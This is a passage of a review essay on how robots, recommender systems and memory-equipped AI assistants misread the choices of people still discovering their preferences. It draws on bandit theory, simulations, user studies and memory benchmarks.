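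Their framework treats behaviour as a single fixed rule that depends on a person's rewards. A learner's rule changes while her rewards stay the same, so the theorems don't cover her directly. But they suggest that her rewards could be hard to infer even when she has almost finished learning, if she still behaves slightly differently from someone who knows her rewards.

In Skalse and Abate's framework, an observer can assume any value of β above zero, however wrong, and still recover the correct ranking. This is possible because they assume that the observer knows the person's exact choice probabilities, as if it had watched her forever, and so has no uncertainty to misjudge.

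## Help based on misread choices

A misread preference can harm a person only once something acts on it. When a robot acts on its estimate of a person's preferences, it also decides part of what she experiences. If she is still learning what she likes, she needs experience to find out, and the robot may keep her from the experiences that would have corrected both its estimate and her own.

Chan and colleagues study this in what they call the assistive multi-armed bandit, which is the inverse bandit problem with an observer that can act. Suppose a robot orders the woman's coffee every morning from one of the two cafés. Each morning

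1. she proposes a café, based on the coffees she has had so far;
2. the robot orders from that café or the other one, based on her proposals and its own past orders;
3. she sees where the coffee came from and finds out whether she likes it.

The robot never sees whether she liked a coffee and must infer this from her later proposals. Regret depends on the coffees she drinks, so a bad proposal does no harm if the robot overrules it. The robot can always match what she would achieve alone by ordering whatever she proposes. To do better, it has to overrule her sometimes, and whether that helps depends on its model of her.

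### A person who knows what she likes

If she is noisily optimal, the robot can help her with a very simple rule, which is to order from the café she has proposed most often. It goes wrong only while her slips are at least as numerous as her good proposals, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially with the number of mornings. Chan and colleagues add up these chances over all future mornings and get a finite total:

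expected regret ≤ Σᵢ (M − mᵢ) / (√f* − √fᵢ)²

The sum runs over the worse options. M is the best average reward, and mᵢ is the average reward of option i. f* is the probability that she proposes the best option, and fᵢ is the probability that she proposes option i. Suppose the new café satisfies her 80% of the time and the regular one 60%, and she proposes the better one on 95% of mornings. The bound is then 0.2/0.564, or about 0.35. However many years the robot orders her coffee, she loses at most about a third of a good coffee in total to its mistakes. Without the robot, she would lose that much to her own slips every 35 mornings.

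No bandit player can guarantee regret this low, because on some problems her regret must keep growing. Helping a learner is at least as hard as playing the bandit alone, because the learner and the robot together never have more information than a single player who sees every reward.

### How the pair gets stuck

Now suppose she is a greedy learner, who always proposes the café with the better average so far, and the robot still orders from the café she has proposed most often. Chan and colleagues sketch a proof that on some problems this pair never stops losing. They use a bandit with "1½ arms", meaning two options, one of which she already knows. Because the claim is only that such a problem exists, one worked example is enough to prove it. The cafés can serve as that example if she knows the regular café's 60% but not the new café's 80%.

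The first step is to show that she stops learning once she proposes the regular café and the robot orders from it. She learns nothing new from that coffee, so her average for the new café is the same the next morning and she proposes the regular one again. The regular café's count of proposals has gone up by one, so the robot orders from it again. The same happens every morning after that.

The second step shows that they can reach such an agreement. Suppose the robot starts work on the morning of the long queue, when she proposes the new café. The coffee is bad with probability 0.2. If it is, her average for the new café is zero, and she proposes the regular one the next morning. Each café then has one proposal. If the robot breaks the tie in favour of the regular café, they are stuck with it. If the robot chooses the new café, she gets a second coffee from there, but even a good one raises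 her average only to 50%. She therefore proposes the regular café again on the third morning, which puts it ahead by two proposals to one, and they are stuck with it.

So they have at least a 20% chance of settling on the worse café forever, which would mean 0.2 fewer good coffees a morning on average. In the long run, her expected regret is therefore at least about 0.04 per morning, whereas the noisily optimal woman's falls to zero.

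The robot causes only part of this problem, because a greedy learner can also get stuck alone. Her chance of abandoning the new café was about 43% without help and is about a quarter with the robot, counting all the later ways the pair can get stuck. The robot is slow to respond when she changes her mind, so after several good coffees it keeps ordering from the new café even after one or two bad ones, which gives her average time to recover. The proof shows that the robot's rule, which loses almost nothing for someone who knows her tastes, can fail a learner permanently, but it doesn't show that she would have done better alone.

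### A robot that makes her try everything

The robot can remove the danger by making sure she keeps getting evidence about every option. It might order from the new café on mornings 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, whatever she proposes, and on other mornings follow her most frequent proposal. (If she didn't know the regular café either, the regular café would need its own schedule.) The scheduled orders never stop, so her average for the new café must approach 80%. She will then propose it every morning, and eventually she will have proposed it more often than the regular café. The scheduled orders also become rarer, with only 100 in the first 10,000 mornings, so the average loss per morning from them approaches zero.

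Chan and colleagues prove that a schedule of this kind works for anyone who proposes the option with the best average more often than any other, even if she also makes random mistakes. The robot has her try the coffees and she judges them, so it doesn't need to know how good any of them was. They suggest that a robot could likewise improve someone's posture by showing her a desk layout she would never have tried on her own.

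The result is limited because it concerns the long run (10,000 mornings is 27 years) and assumes that she doesn't mind letting the robot overrule her. A real person who disliked her first coffee from the new café might well cancel the order on the fourth morning.

Chan and colleagues also trained a robot, in simulation, that had to choose each round between acting itself and letting the person act. When they trained it to help a learner, it first tried the arms about equally often so that she could form good estimates. Then it let her choose, to see which arm she picked, and spent the remaining rounds on that arm. When they trained it to help a noisily optimal person, it skipped the opening trials, which would have taught her nothing.

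### Learners who are easy to help

Chan and colleagues show that the best learners do not always make the best partners. Their example is the win-stay, lose-shift learner, who repeats an arm only after a payoff. On her own she does badly, because she leaves even an excellent arm the first time it yields no payoff, and her regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

However, a robot that knows her strategy can work out every reward from her proposals. If the last coffee came from the new café, it was good if she proposes the new café again and bad if she proposes the regular one. The robot can then play the bandit as well as the best possible player by overruling her whenever she leaves a good café too soon. In simulation, the pair's regret over 50 rounds was 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted learner. Alone, the same person would have had a regret of about 7.25.

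More generally, the robot can only do as well as her proposals are informative. If it is to choose a worse arm with probability at most f, out of N arms, her proposals must carry at least

(1 − f)·log₂N − 1

bits of information about which arm is best, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. With four arms and f = 0.1, that comes to 0.8 bits. (With two arms the figure is never above zero, so the bound says nothing about the cafés.) In the simulations, strategies that revealed more in the first five rounds led to lower regret with help, with a correlation of −0.82. Chan and colleagues also made some strategies less random, and these tended to be easier to help.

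All this depends on the robot knowing how to interpret her actions. Coordinating on what those actions mean is hard even when the person already knows her own preferences. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who have to work out that meaning as they go. The person sees her current preference in every round, and the assistant sees the reward after it acts, so both know more than their counterparts in the assistive bandit. Even so, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false, the best long-run guarantee any efficient algorithm can give is about 63% of the reward the ideal pair would get.

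### The cost of a wrong model

To measure the harm, Chan and colleagues simulated a noisily optimal person and the same five kinds of learner they used to test for over-confidence, over the full 50 rounds of their four-armed bandit. For each kind of person, they trained a neural network to act as her robot. They then paired every robot with every kind of person, including kinds it had not been trained for, and averaged the regret over 100,000 runs.

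The table shows the change in total reward compared with no help. Each row is a kind of person, and each column is the kind the robot assumed. The best arm gives a reward about 40 times in 50 rounds on average, so a change of −4 means losing about a tenth of the most she could get on average.

| Person | Epsilon-greedy | Win-stay, lose-shift | Thompson | Upper credible limit | Gittins | Noisily optimal |
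|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Gittins | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Noisily optimal | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | 1.46 |

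The last column shows that a robot that assumed noisy optimality left four of the five learners worse off than if it had done as they proposed. The epsilon-greedy learner lost the most, probably because the robot blocked much of her exploration. She discovers overlooked arms by occasionally proposing one at random, and a robot that treats these proposals as mistakes will tend to filter them out.

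Chan and colleagues report but do not explain the exception, the learner who uses an upper credible limit. Perhaps the robot helped her by removing the noise in her choices, while her optimism about unfamiliar arms made her propose them often enough to get them. This fits the contrast with the epsilon-greedy learner, but it can't fully explain the results, because the Thompson sampling learner also explores at random and lost only 0.19.

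Some of the harm probably comes from imperfect training. The robot that correctly assumed a Gittins learner still left her 0.71 worse off, although it could have avoided any loss by copying her proposals. Chan and colleagues attribute this to their approximate training method. Small losses in the table therefore prove little, but the loss of 3.95 is much too large to dismiss as a result of imperfect training.

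Assuming the wrong model of how the person learns was usually less harmful than assuming she already knew her preferences, giving a better result in 16 of the 20 possible pairings. In one exception, a win-stay, lose-shift learner lost 2.21 with a robot that assumed she was a Gittins player, slightly more than the 1.97 she lost with the robot that assumed noisy optimality. Even so, a wrong model of learning left the person worse off than no help in 11 of the 20 pairings. The epsilon-greedy learner gained only from the robot that had trained for her.

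The robot that assumed epsilon-greedy learning (first column) helped everyone except the Gittins learner, who hardly needed help. Averaged over the five learners, it gained 0.81, the best result of the six assumptions, while the robot that assumed noisy optimality lost 1.27, the worst. The epsilon-greedy robot even helped the noisily optimal person a little, as did all but one of the robots that assumed she was learning. In these simulations, at least, a designer who didn't know how people learn would have been safer mistaking an expert for a learner than the reverse. But the average counts all five strategies equally, and nobody knows how common each of them is among real people.

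Chan and colleagues found a similar pattern when the person and the robot took turns, and when the robot decided each round whether to act or let her choose. In both versions, help that ignored her learning was worse than no help in almost every case.

The simulations leave out much of what a robot would face in someone's home. Each simulated person followed one strategy from a short list, however often the robot overruled her. A real person might start to exaggerate her proposals, or stop making them. The arms also never changed, and no choice affected which options were available later, as using the last of the milk would in a kitchen. Chan and colleagues name both the simple strategies and the unchanging environment as significant limitations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the theory of observing a learner to changing situations, but leave open what an observer could gain by also acting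 through her.

### Experiments with people

Several experiments with human participants come close to the assistive bandit, though each changes something important. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018), 52 people played six slot machines for 30 rounds at a time, alone and with each of four computer advisers. Participants first said which machine they wanted, then saw the adviser's suggestion, and then chose freely. The advisers learned directly from the payoffs, so they didn't need to infer anything from participants' choices. The study therefore can't show how much harm misreading those choices does, but it does test whether advisers that play better also help more.

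People alone had an average regret of 23. An adviser using the upper-confidence rule also had a regret of 23 alone, and a second adviser, using a version whose bonus for unfamiliar machines shrank to zero by the last round, had a regret of 22. Yet people did about 6 points better with the second adviser than with the first. A third adviser, which was mostly greedy but made 10% of its choices at random, did much worse alone, with a regret of 36, but people did about as well with it as with the upper-confidence adviser. An adviser's own regret was therefore a poor guide to how much it helped. This is broadly consistent with the simulations, although they varied the skill of the person rather than the helper.

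Participants switched to the adviser's suggestion only about 4% of the time, or roughly once in 30 rounds. The advice seems to have influenced them more gradually. Without advice, people took an average of 5.4 rounds to choose what the best adviser would have suggested, compared with fewer than two when they saw its suggestions. This matters for any robot that learns from choices, because a person's later proposals will partly reflect the robot's own earlier advice.

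Pandya and colleagues also noticed two styles of play. Of the 21 people who explored first and then settled down, 57% got their best score with the adviser whose exploration also tapered off. Of the 31 who explored at a steady rate, 16% did best with that adviser and 39% with the mostly greedy one. The researchers sorted people into these groups by hand after seeing the data, so the finding is tentative. If it holds up, a robot would need to know how a particular person explores, as the table of simulated learners also suggests.

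*Partner-Aware Algorithms in Decentralized Cooperative Bandit Teams* (Bıyık, Lalitha and colleagues, 2021) tested a robot with poorer information than its human partner, as in the assistive bandit. Fifty-eight people stacked burgers with the robot, most of them through an online interface. The person and the robot each chose part of the stacking order without seeing the other's choice. The person saw whether each customer was satisfied, while the robot detected only half of the satisfied customers. One version of the robot ignored its partner and kept working towards the burger it had selected to test. The other predicted the person's next choice from recent ones and chose its own part to fit. Over 20 burgers, regret was 3.6 with the first robot and 2.7 with the second, and participants said the first was more insistent on bad burgers.

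This is good evidence that a robot with less information should follow a partner who has more, but weaker evidence about preferences, because the tastes belonged to the customers and the robot could observe some of them directly. Both robots had also practised on 20 burgers with a simulated partner, so participants met them after the earliest and most uncertain stage of learning.

*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) compares robots that expect people to learn with robots that don't. In one simulation, a person steers a robot arm towards one of three trays without noticing that only one has room. A robot that assumed her goal was fixed pushed too weakly towards the right tray, then gave up after a struggle and followed her. A robot that expected her to learn pushed harder at the start, and she then changed her mind and needed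 less help. Unlike a robot trying to discover her tastes, though, the simulated robot had the right answer from the start.

Tian and colleagues ran a narrower test with real people. Ten participants steered a robot arm that drifted to one side, and they learned to steer it better when the robot first exaggerated the drift to teach them about it. They were learning how the robot moved, not what they liked. A robot can evidently speed up some kinds of human learning, but ten people with technical backgrounds are too few to show how widely this applies.

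A robot can also use exploratory choices without treating them as preferences. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) asked 25 people to design signals for a small household robot, such as a sound and a head movement to show that it had found a lost item. Participants could search through thousands of videos, sounds and movements and try out any that looked interesting. The researchers then trained a model to place two behaviours closer together if a person had tried both or ignored both than if the person had tried only one.

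The training treats the two groups symmetrically, so it doesn't assume that people liked what they tried. It learns only which differences between behaviours they paid attention to. To learn what people preferred, Dennler and colleagues asked 42 other people to rank behaviours. They needed fewer answers than when they used features learned from the behaviours alone. They did not compare this with a robot that treated every trial as a preference, so the study doesn't measure how much harm that misreading would have done.

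## Recommender systems whose users are still finding out what they like

Recommender systems infer preferences from far more choices than a household robot would observe, but they learn very little from each one. A podcast app records which episodes a listener plays, skips or finishes, but not whether she enjoyed them, and few listeners rate anything. Suppose a new subscriber who has never heard a history podcast plays one that the app recommends. The app counts a play, but this is about as uninformative about her taste as the first visit to the new café.

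In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) describe an idealised recommender that has exact data on how much each user would value each item, and whose users never change their preferences. They state that these assumptions fail in practice, and they want recommenders to reduce their uncertainty by exploring or by asking users what they prefer. Asking works less well when users don't know what they prefer either.

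### What an acceptance means

The cautious user modelled by Yao and colleagues shows how little an acceptance can mean. For each kind of podcast, she keeps an average of how much she has enjoyed it and a range of plausible values around that average. Leaving out a factor for changes in her confidence, the range extends in each direction by

√(2α · ln n / nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of episodes of that kind she has played, n is the number she has played in total, and α measures her willingness to explore. She skips a recommendation only if the top of its range is no higher than the bottom of another kind's range.

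Suppose α = 1, and let one unit of enjoyment be the amount by which it typically varies from one episode to the next. After ten comedy episodes and ten history episodes, her average is 1 for comedy and 0 for history. Both ranges extend 0.77 on either side of the average, so history could be worth as much as 0.77 to her and comedy as little as 0.23. She therefore plays another history episode when the app recommends it. If her averages stay the same, she will keep accepting both kinds until she has heard 34 episodes of each. An app that measures preference by counting plays would by then rate the two equally, although she has enjoyed comedy far more.

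The app learns more from her first skipped history episode than from those 68 plays, because the skip shows that she now considers comedy clearly better. Yao and colleagues build their method around this difference.

### How many recommendations it takes

Early rejections can be wrong too, since a few bad episodes may put her off a kind of podcast she would have come to love. With α = 1, the chance that her average for one kind is beyond a given end of its range is at most about 1/n. After 100 plays that is 1%, and the app can't safely assume that her rejections are wrong much less often than that. It has to wait until she has accepted about 1/δ recommendations to reduce its own risk of error to δ, and longer if there are many kinds to compare.

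If the app could measure how much she enjoyed each episode, it could calculate its own ranges and make them as cautious as necessary. The number of interactions would then grow only with log(1/δ), where δ is the risk of error. When certainty is the main obstacle, cutting that risk from 10% to 0.1% takes about 100 times as many interactions with an exploring user, but only about three times as many if the app can measure her enjoyment.

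Yao and colleagues prove that no method can manage with substantially fewer recommendations. They construct two users with different favourites whose responses, with probability at least 2δ, are identical until they have accepted roughly 1/δ recommendations. An app that stops sooner can't distinguish them in that case, so for at least one of them it will name the wrong favourite with probability at least δ. For other values of α, the number of accepted recommendations is about (1/δ)^(1/α), which is smaller for more exploratory users. These users need stronger evidence to reject something, so their rejections are more reliable but take longer to appear.

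Their own method has two stages. With α = 1 and K items, the app

1. recommends one item until she rejects it, moves on to the next, and repeats the whole round until she has accepted 2K/δ recommendations;
2. then always recommends the remaining item she has accepted least often, and drops an item as soon as she rejects it.

The first stage gives her enough experience to judge the items, and the second uses her judgements. Yao and colleagues compared this two-stage method with three others on 1,000 simulated problems for each setting. In every problem, the best item was worth 0.5 more than the second-best. The table shows how often each method identified the best of 100 items.

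| Method | Allowed risk of error δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Two stages, modelling exploration | 100% | 100% |
| Track-and-Stop, which treats responses as independent and stationary | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| EXP3, which allows for responses with no fixed pattern | 40.0% | 93.0% |
| Recommend everything equally often, then name the most accepted item | 9.2% | 79.4% |

With δ = 0.1, the two-stage method needed 10,449 recommendations on average, and the researchers gave the equal-recommendation method the same number, about 104 per item. By then, the user's ranges extend by about 0.4 in each direction, so she will typically still accept anything within about 0.8 of the best item. She has therefore accepted several items nearly every time, and the method has to pick among them more or less at random.

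The user can rule out a runner-up that is 0.5 worse only after trying both items about 300 times each. With δ = 0.005, the method has 40,246 recommendations, or about 400 per item, so she starts to reject the runner-up and the best item pulls ahead. An intermediate test with 20,344 recommendations succeeded only 13.0% of the time, because about 200 per item was still too few. A more exploratory user, with α = 2, would need to try each of the two more than 600 times. For her, the method succeeded 2.5% of the time with δ = 0.1 and only 5.6% with δ = 0.005, which gave it about 255 recommendations per item.

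The 9.2% is striking, but it comes from a very crude method compared with one designed for exactly this simulated user. Track-and-Stop, which also has the wrong model of her, did far better, though with δ = 0.1 it needed 58% more recommendations than the two-stage method. The wrong model affected its error rate more than the number of recommendations it needed. With the permitted risk of error set at 1%, it named the wrong item in 7% of runs.

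The two-stage method's accuracy advantage also shrank when the user answered at random 10% of the time. Yao and colleagues adapted the method to drop an item only after several rejections. With 100 items and δ = 0.1, the adapted method succeeded in 91.1% of runs, compared with 89.1% for Track-and-Stop, and still needed about a third fewer recommendations.

Another test gave all the methods the same opening stage, so that the user had plenty of experience before the comparison began. With 100 items and δ = 0.02, none of the three rivals succeeded in more than 20.3% of runs. Evidently, even when the user is well informed, the app also has to interpret her rejections correctly.

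Making 10,449 recommendations would take about seven months at 50 a day, and few people would keep using an app that recommended every item so many times. Yao and colleagues suggest treating the "items" as categories, which makes the task more realistic. With five categories and δ = 0.1, their method needed 737 recommendations, which would take about two weeks at the same rate.

### When recommendations limit what users learn

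An app can also make its user's judgement worse. If its early guesses lean towards comedy, she hears mostly comedy and remains a poor judge of history. She then turns down the history podcast she would have loved, and because she never hears it, she turns it down again the next time. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) calls this a vicious circle, in which biased recommendations bias what she learns, and her biased responses then bias the next recommendations.

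In the model, the app offers two items in each round, and the user chooses one and finds out how much she likes it. Every item has d features, such as how funny a podcast is or how much history it contains, and its reward to the user is a weighted sum of those features. She doesn't know the weights at first. Her estimates become accurate only for combinations of features she has experienced, and she may be optimistic, pessimistic or indifferent about unfamiliar ones.

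The app doesn't need to know exactly how she learns. It needs only limits on how wrong she can be, which the model expresses with a constant c and a number γ between 0 and 1/2. A larger γ allows for slower learning or stronger exploration. Apart from logarithmic factors and some constants, the regret of their method after T rounds is at most

c · d² · T^(1/2 + γ)

Making 100 times as many recommendations reduces the bound on regret per recommendation to a tenth if γ is close to zero, and to about a third if γ is 0.25. If γ is 1/2, the bound doesn't shrink, because her estimates may stay a fixed distance from the truth forever, and an app that learns only from her choices can't discover a preference she never discovers herself.

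While a user's answers are still too unreliable to use, the method offers her two items that both include the features she knows least about, so she learns something about those features whichever she chooses. The app updates its own estimate of what she likes only when it predicts that her answer will be accurate enough. After a set number of rounds, it mostly recommends what she likes best according to that estimate.

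Yao and colleagues also prove that regret must grow at least in proportion to √T, so their bound is nearly the best possible when γ is close to zero. They leave open how well a better method could do for slower learners. In their simulations, their method had lower regret than three existing methods for learning from pairwise choices. One of the three did reasonably well when the user started with good knowledge of every feature, but much worse when her knowledge was uneven. Each result averages ten runs on the same problem, so the simulations illustrate the theory but don't show how common such failures are.

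The practical advice is to show people a varied selection, which should help both the user and the app. This is harder in practice than in the model, because the simulated user always chooses one of the two items, while a real listener who is offered two unfamiliar podcasts can close the app.

### Visible ratings can mislead as well

*Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems* (Schmit and Riquelme, 2018) shows that, for a reason unrelated to exploration, ratings can mislead a platform even if users honestly report how much they enjoyed everything.

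Suppose a travel site lists two hotels whose true average qualities are 7 and 6.5. Each guest has a 20% chance of having a private reason to like the first hotel, such as being near a friend, and an independent 20% chance of having a reason to like the second. A reason adds one point to her rating of that hotel. If the site shows the true qualities, guests choose the second hotel only if they have a reason to like it and no reason to like the first. They rate it 7.5 on average. Everyone else goes to the first hotel, and only 24% of them have a reason to like it, so its average rating is 7.24. The worse hotel now has the higher rating, and the site starts recommending it to guests who have no particular reason to go there.

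Statisticians call an estimate inconsistent if it doesn't approach the true value as it uses more data. Schmit and Riquelme prove that average ratings can be inconsistent, and that the platform may then keep misleading a constant fraction of its users. Methods that balance exploration with exploitation, including versions of the upper-confidence rule and Thompson sampling, have the same problem if their scores converge to these averages. The proof covers all-or-nothing preferences like those in the example, when the gap in quality isn't too large. Simulations with other kinds of preference gave similar results.

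These guests know their own tastes, and the bias arises because the platform doesn't know why they chose each hotel. The result therefore supports the case against naive averages but is only an analogy for users who are still learning. It also suggests asking guests how the hotel compared with what they had expected. Their private reasons for choosing it would cancel out, since they were already part of the expectation. The platform could then learn the hotels' true qualities, and the variety of its guests' tastes would provide most of the exploration it needs. Schmit and Riquelme haven't tested whether people can answer this question well, and a platform can't ask it of someone who only clicks. If the user is still exploring, her expectation might also be wrong about her own taste as well as about the hotel.

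### Evidence from real platforms

No field study seems to isolate exploration as the cause of a recommender's mistakes. The studies of food-delivery orders, Deezer plays and the video platform were not designed to. A cleaner study would let a random half of new users sample a range of items without the recommender recording it. If exploration causes the errors, the recommender should then estimate that half's preferences more accurately than the other half's from the same number of later choices.

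The closest evidence so far comes from users' own accounts. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 people about apps such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Xiaohongshu, where people share posts about topics such as fashion and travel. One participant watched a couple of videos about OpenAI, and then his feed was flooded with content about AI. Another searched for exam centres because she needed the information, but the app responded as if she had revealed an interest. It showed her posts about good-luck rituals for exams, which she didn't believe in and which made her anxious.

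These cases look very much like the misreading that the models predict, but nobody checked what the apps had inferred. Another participant complained that her feed was still full of an anime series after she had moved on to a new one. Her taste had changed, and the app may have been right about her at first. The interviews took place between December 2022 and April 2023, and 25 of the 34 participants were aged 18 to 25, so we can't tell from them how common such complaints are among users generally.

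### What users do to avoid being misread

Many of these participants tried to correct their feeds. Twenty-one had marked posts as "Not interested", the most common way of giving an app direct feedback. Some found that this worked slowly, or that the app kept recommending related posts. Others relied on signals they expected the app to pick up. Twenty deliberately ignored or swiped past posts, 19 started new searches, and 14 clicked on things partly to see more of them. Twelve stopped using an app for a while or switched to another. The man whose feed was full of AI saw less of it after taking a break.

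Li and colleagues list 15 things people did deliberately to influence their feeds, and classify each as either positive or negative. Someone who was only trying something out needs a neutral option, such as a way to tell the app not to count a play. If our podcast listener marks the history episode as "Not interested", she tells the app that she dislikes history, when she doesn't yet know whether she does. If she does nothing, the app counts her play as a sign that she likes history.

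Xiaohongshu also lets users turn off personalisation for the whole feed, which removes good recommendations along with bad ones. Three participants had tried this, because of privacy concerns or to avoid becoming addicted, and all three turned personalisation back on because the feed became less relevant and less engaging.

People also change their choices to influence what they will be shown. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who would enjoy a cat video but expects that clicking on it will bring many more. Suppose the video is worth 1 to her, and she expects a click to fill the next ten places in her feed with cat videos worth 0.3 each instead of a mix of videos worth 0.5 each. She would gain 1 now by clicking but lose 2 later, so she scrolls past. If this were the last time she used the app, she would click. The app would treat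 her scrolling past as a lack of interest in cats, when she just doesn't want ten cat videos in a row.

Like an explorer, she gives up something now for a better result later, but she is trying to control the app's model of her, not to learn anything herself.

Cen and colleagues tested for this behaviour with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657 of them. Participants listened in two five-minute sessions, and the player played randomly chosen songs regardless of what they did. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, told others that it would pay more attention to how long they listened, and told the rest nothing new. Separately, the researchers told half the participants at the start that they would receive personal recommendations at the end.

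Participants who thought the algorithm gave the most weight to likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who thought it gave the most weight to listening time. People who are told that likes count might press "like" more often just to be helpful. The researchers argue that this desire to please them can't be the main explanation, because participants who expected personal recommendations also behaved differently from those who didn't on almost every measure.

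This is strong evidence that people adapt their choices to what they believe about an algorithm, at least for ten minutes in an experiment. The experiment doesn't measure how often they do so while exploring. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they did something similar on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it. Others browsed in incognito mode or kept separate accounts for different moods, and some said they didn't want an algorithm to pigeonhole them.

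Incognito browsing is a workaround for the missing neutral option. Our listener could try the history podcast there without affecting her recommendations, but she would lose those recommendations while she did so, and the app would have no record of her new interest if she ended up loving history. She might also decide that one history podcast isn't worth the risk of a feed full of them, and never try it. In that case, the app's tendency to treat exploration as preference would make her explore less, so she would learn less about what she likes and the app would have less data about it.

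### Assistants that remember

AI assistants that remember earlier conversations raise the same problem. Suppose someone asks an assistant about nearby pottery classes because she wonders whether she would enjoy pottery. If the assistant stores "likes pottery", it may suggest pottery holidays for years, and she may never see the note that caused this. Storing "asked about pottery classes in March" would be equally useful for following up, and it would not record a preference she may not have.

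Assistants tend to store lasting characteristics more than passing states. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 entries from ChatGPT's memory of real users. Nearly all the participants (97%) had at least one entry recording a desire, and 68% had at least one recording an intention. Passing states such as emotions and perceptions made up only 20% of the mental states recorded. This is reasonable, since most passing states aren't worth keeping, but it means that a newly formed wish may be stored alongside wishes the user has had for years. The figures don't show how many of the recorded desires came from a single question.

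Some researchers' prompts for language models state the revealed-preference assumption almost word for word. A prompt in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) tells the model that if a user has often chosen a value in the past, it should "assume this is their preference". Under that rule, 34 plays of a history podcast would count as a preference for history. *EpiPersona* (2026) asks a model to identify a stable preference from just one chosen answer and one rejected answer, but lets it return nothing if it can't reasonably infer one.

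*MemBubble* (2026) tries to guard against this by instructing the model not to store one-off requests, such as asking for a cover letter, or a user's state at a particular moment. The instructions also say that extracting nothing is a common and valid result. But they allow the model to store "durable curiosity or interests", so it still has to judge whether someone who asks about pottery is durably curious, and one question is very little evidence for that.

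An assistant can go wrong by storing a preference that the user doesn't have, or by applying a real preference where it doesn't belong. Most of the recent tests concern the second error. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) introduced RPEval, a benchmark in which remembered preferences suit some requests better than others. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) includes prompts that make a model decide whether each preference is relevant before it answers. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that models attended substantially more to retrieved memories than to the user's question, even after adjusting for length. According to *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), OP-Bench covers irrelevant personalisation, repetition and flattery, while PersistBench covers memories that leak from one area of life into another.

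*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes something closer to a casual remark becoming a fixed trait. In one of its examples, a user says that he likes to be done once the basics are covered and doesn't need to hear every option when he wants a quick recommendation. A summary could shorten this to a general preference for quick checks over thorough ones, and an assistant might then apply it to professional work. But the instructions for writing these conversations favour preferences that sound like stable traits and will survive being summarised, and they discourage one-time choices. The test can therefore show what happens after a trait has entered the memory, but not how often a one-off choice becomes a trait.

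*HabitusMem* (2026) includes small tests of gifts and of preferences that users had taken back. In the gift test, the user says early on that she has got into jasmine tea, and a later entry in the stored memory records some as a birthday present for her sister. The assistant was supposed to treat the tea as a gift and not as the user's own interest, but did so in none of ten cases with one language model and one of ten with another. That mistake is understandable, because the user had said that she liked jasmine tea. The retraction test is more worrying. After the user had withdrawn a preference, the assistant got none of ten answers right with plain records of what she had said, and one of ten with more structured records. Ten cases are far too few for a reliable rate, but someone who tries pottery, hates it and says so would expect the assistant to stop bringing it up.

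A wrongly stored preference won't always affect what the assistant does. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences and found that they could often recall a preference correctly but failed to act on it. That test used invented users, as did many of the others. No one seems to have directly tested how often assistants record one-off questions as lasting preferences. Such a test would not be hard to run. Researchers could have people ask a single question about something new to them, ask them a month later whether they like it, and compare their answers with what the assistant has stored and how it has used that information since.

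## When the error fades and when it can be detected

Most people stop experimenting eventually. The woman with the new desk finds a layout that suits her, and the podcast listener works out whether she likes history. After that, their choices are much better evidence of what they like. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that waiting for these later choices works for a broad class of learners, but also that it can't reveal everything an observer might want to know.

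### Copying her last choice

Their learner has a total regret of at most f(T) after T rounds. If f(T) grows more slowly than T, her average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. In each round the observer names the option it thinks is best for her, and it loses the difference in reward between her best option and the one it named. It can keep its total loss to at most

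1 + f(T)

by always naming whatever she chose last.

This works because the observer guesses whatever she chose in the previous round, so it repeats her loss from that round. Its total loss is therefore the sum of her losses in every round but the last, plus the loss from its first guess, which it makes blind and which adds at most 1. Where choices change the situation, the observer can copy what she last did in the same situation, so it guesses blind at most once per situation.

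Suppose her regret over T coffees is at most √T. After 100 coffees, the observer has lost at most 11 good ones, an average of 0.11 per coffee. After 10,000 coffees, it has lost at most 101, an average of about 0.01 per coffee.

An observer that counts choices will also eventually identify the better café. If one café is better by 0.2, each visit to the worse one adds 0.2 to her regret, so a regret of √T after T visits allows at most 5√T visits to the worse café. That is less than half the total once she has made more than 100 visits, so from then on she must have visited the better café more often. If the cafés differ by only 0.02, the observer might need 10,000 visits to be sure of ranking them correctly, but until then its mistake would do her very little harm.

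So the error fades for someone whose average regret vanishes, but the observer can't tell from the bound when this has happened. Under the upper-confidence rule, for example, she may go back to a neglected café at any time, and an observer that copies her will then be wrong for a day. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that an option gives the same reward every time, and they leave open how well their results apply to random rewards. The copying argument should still apply, because it depends only on the average rewards.

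### How much better one option is

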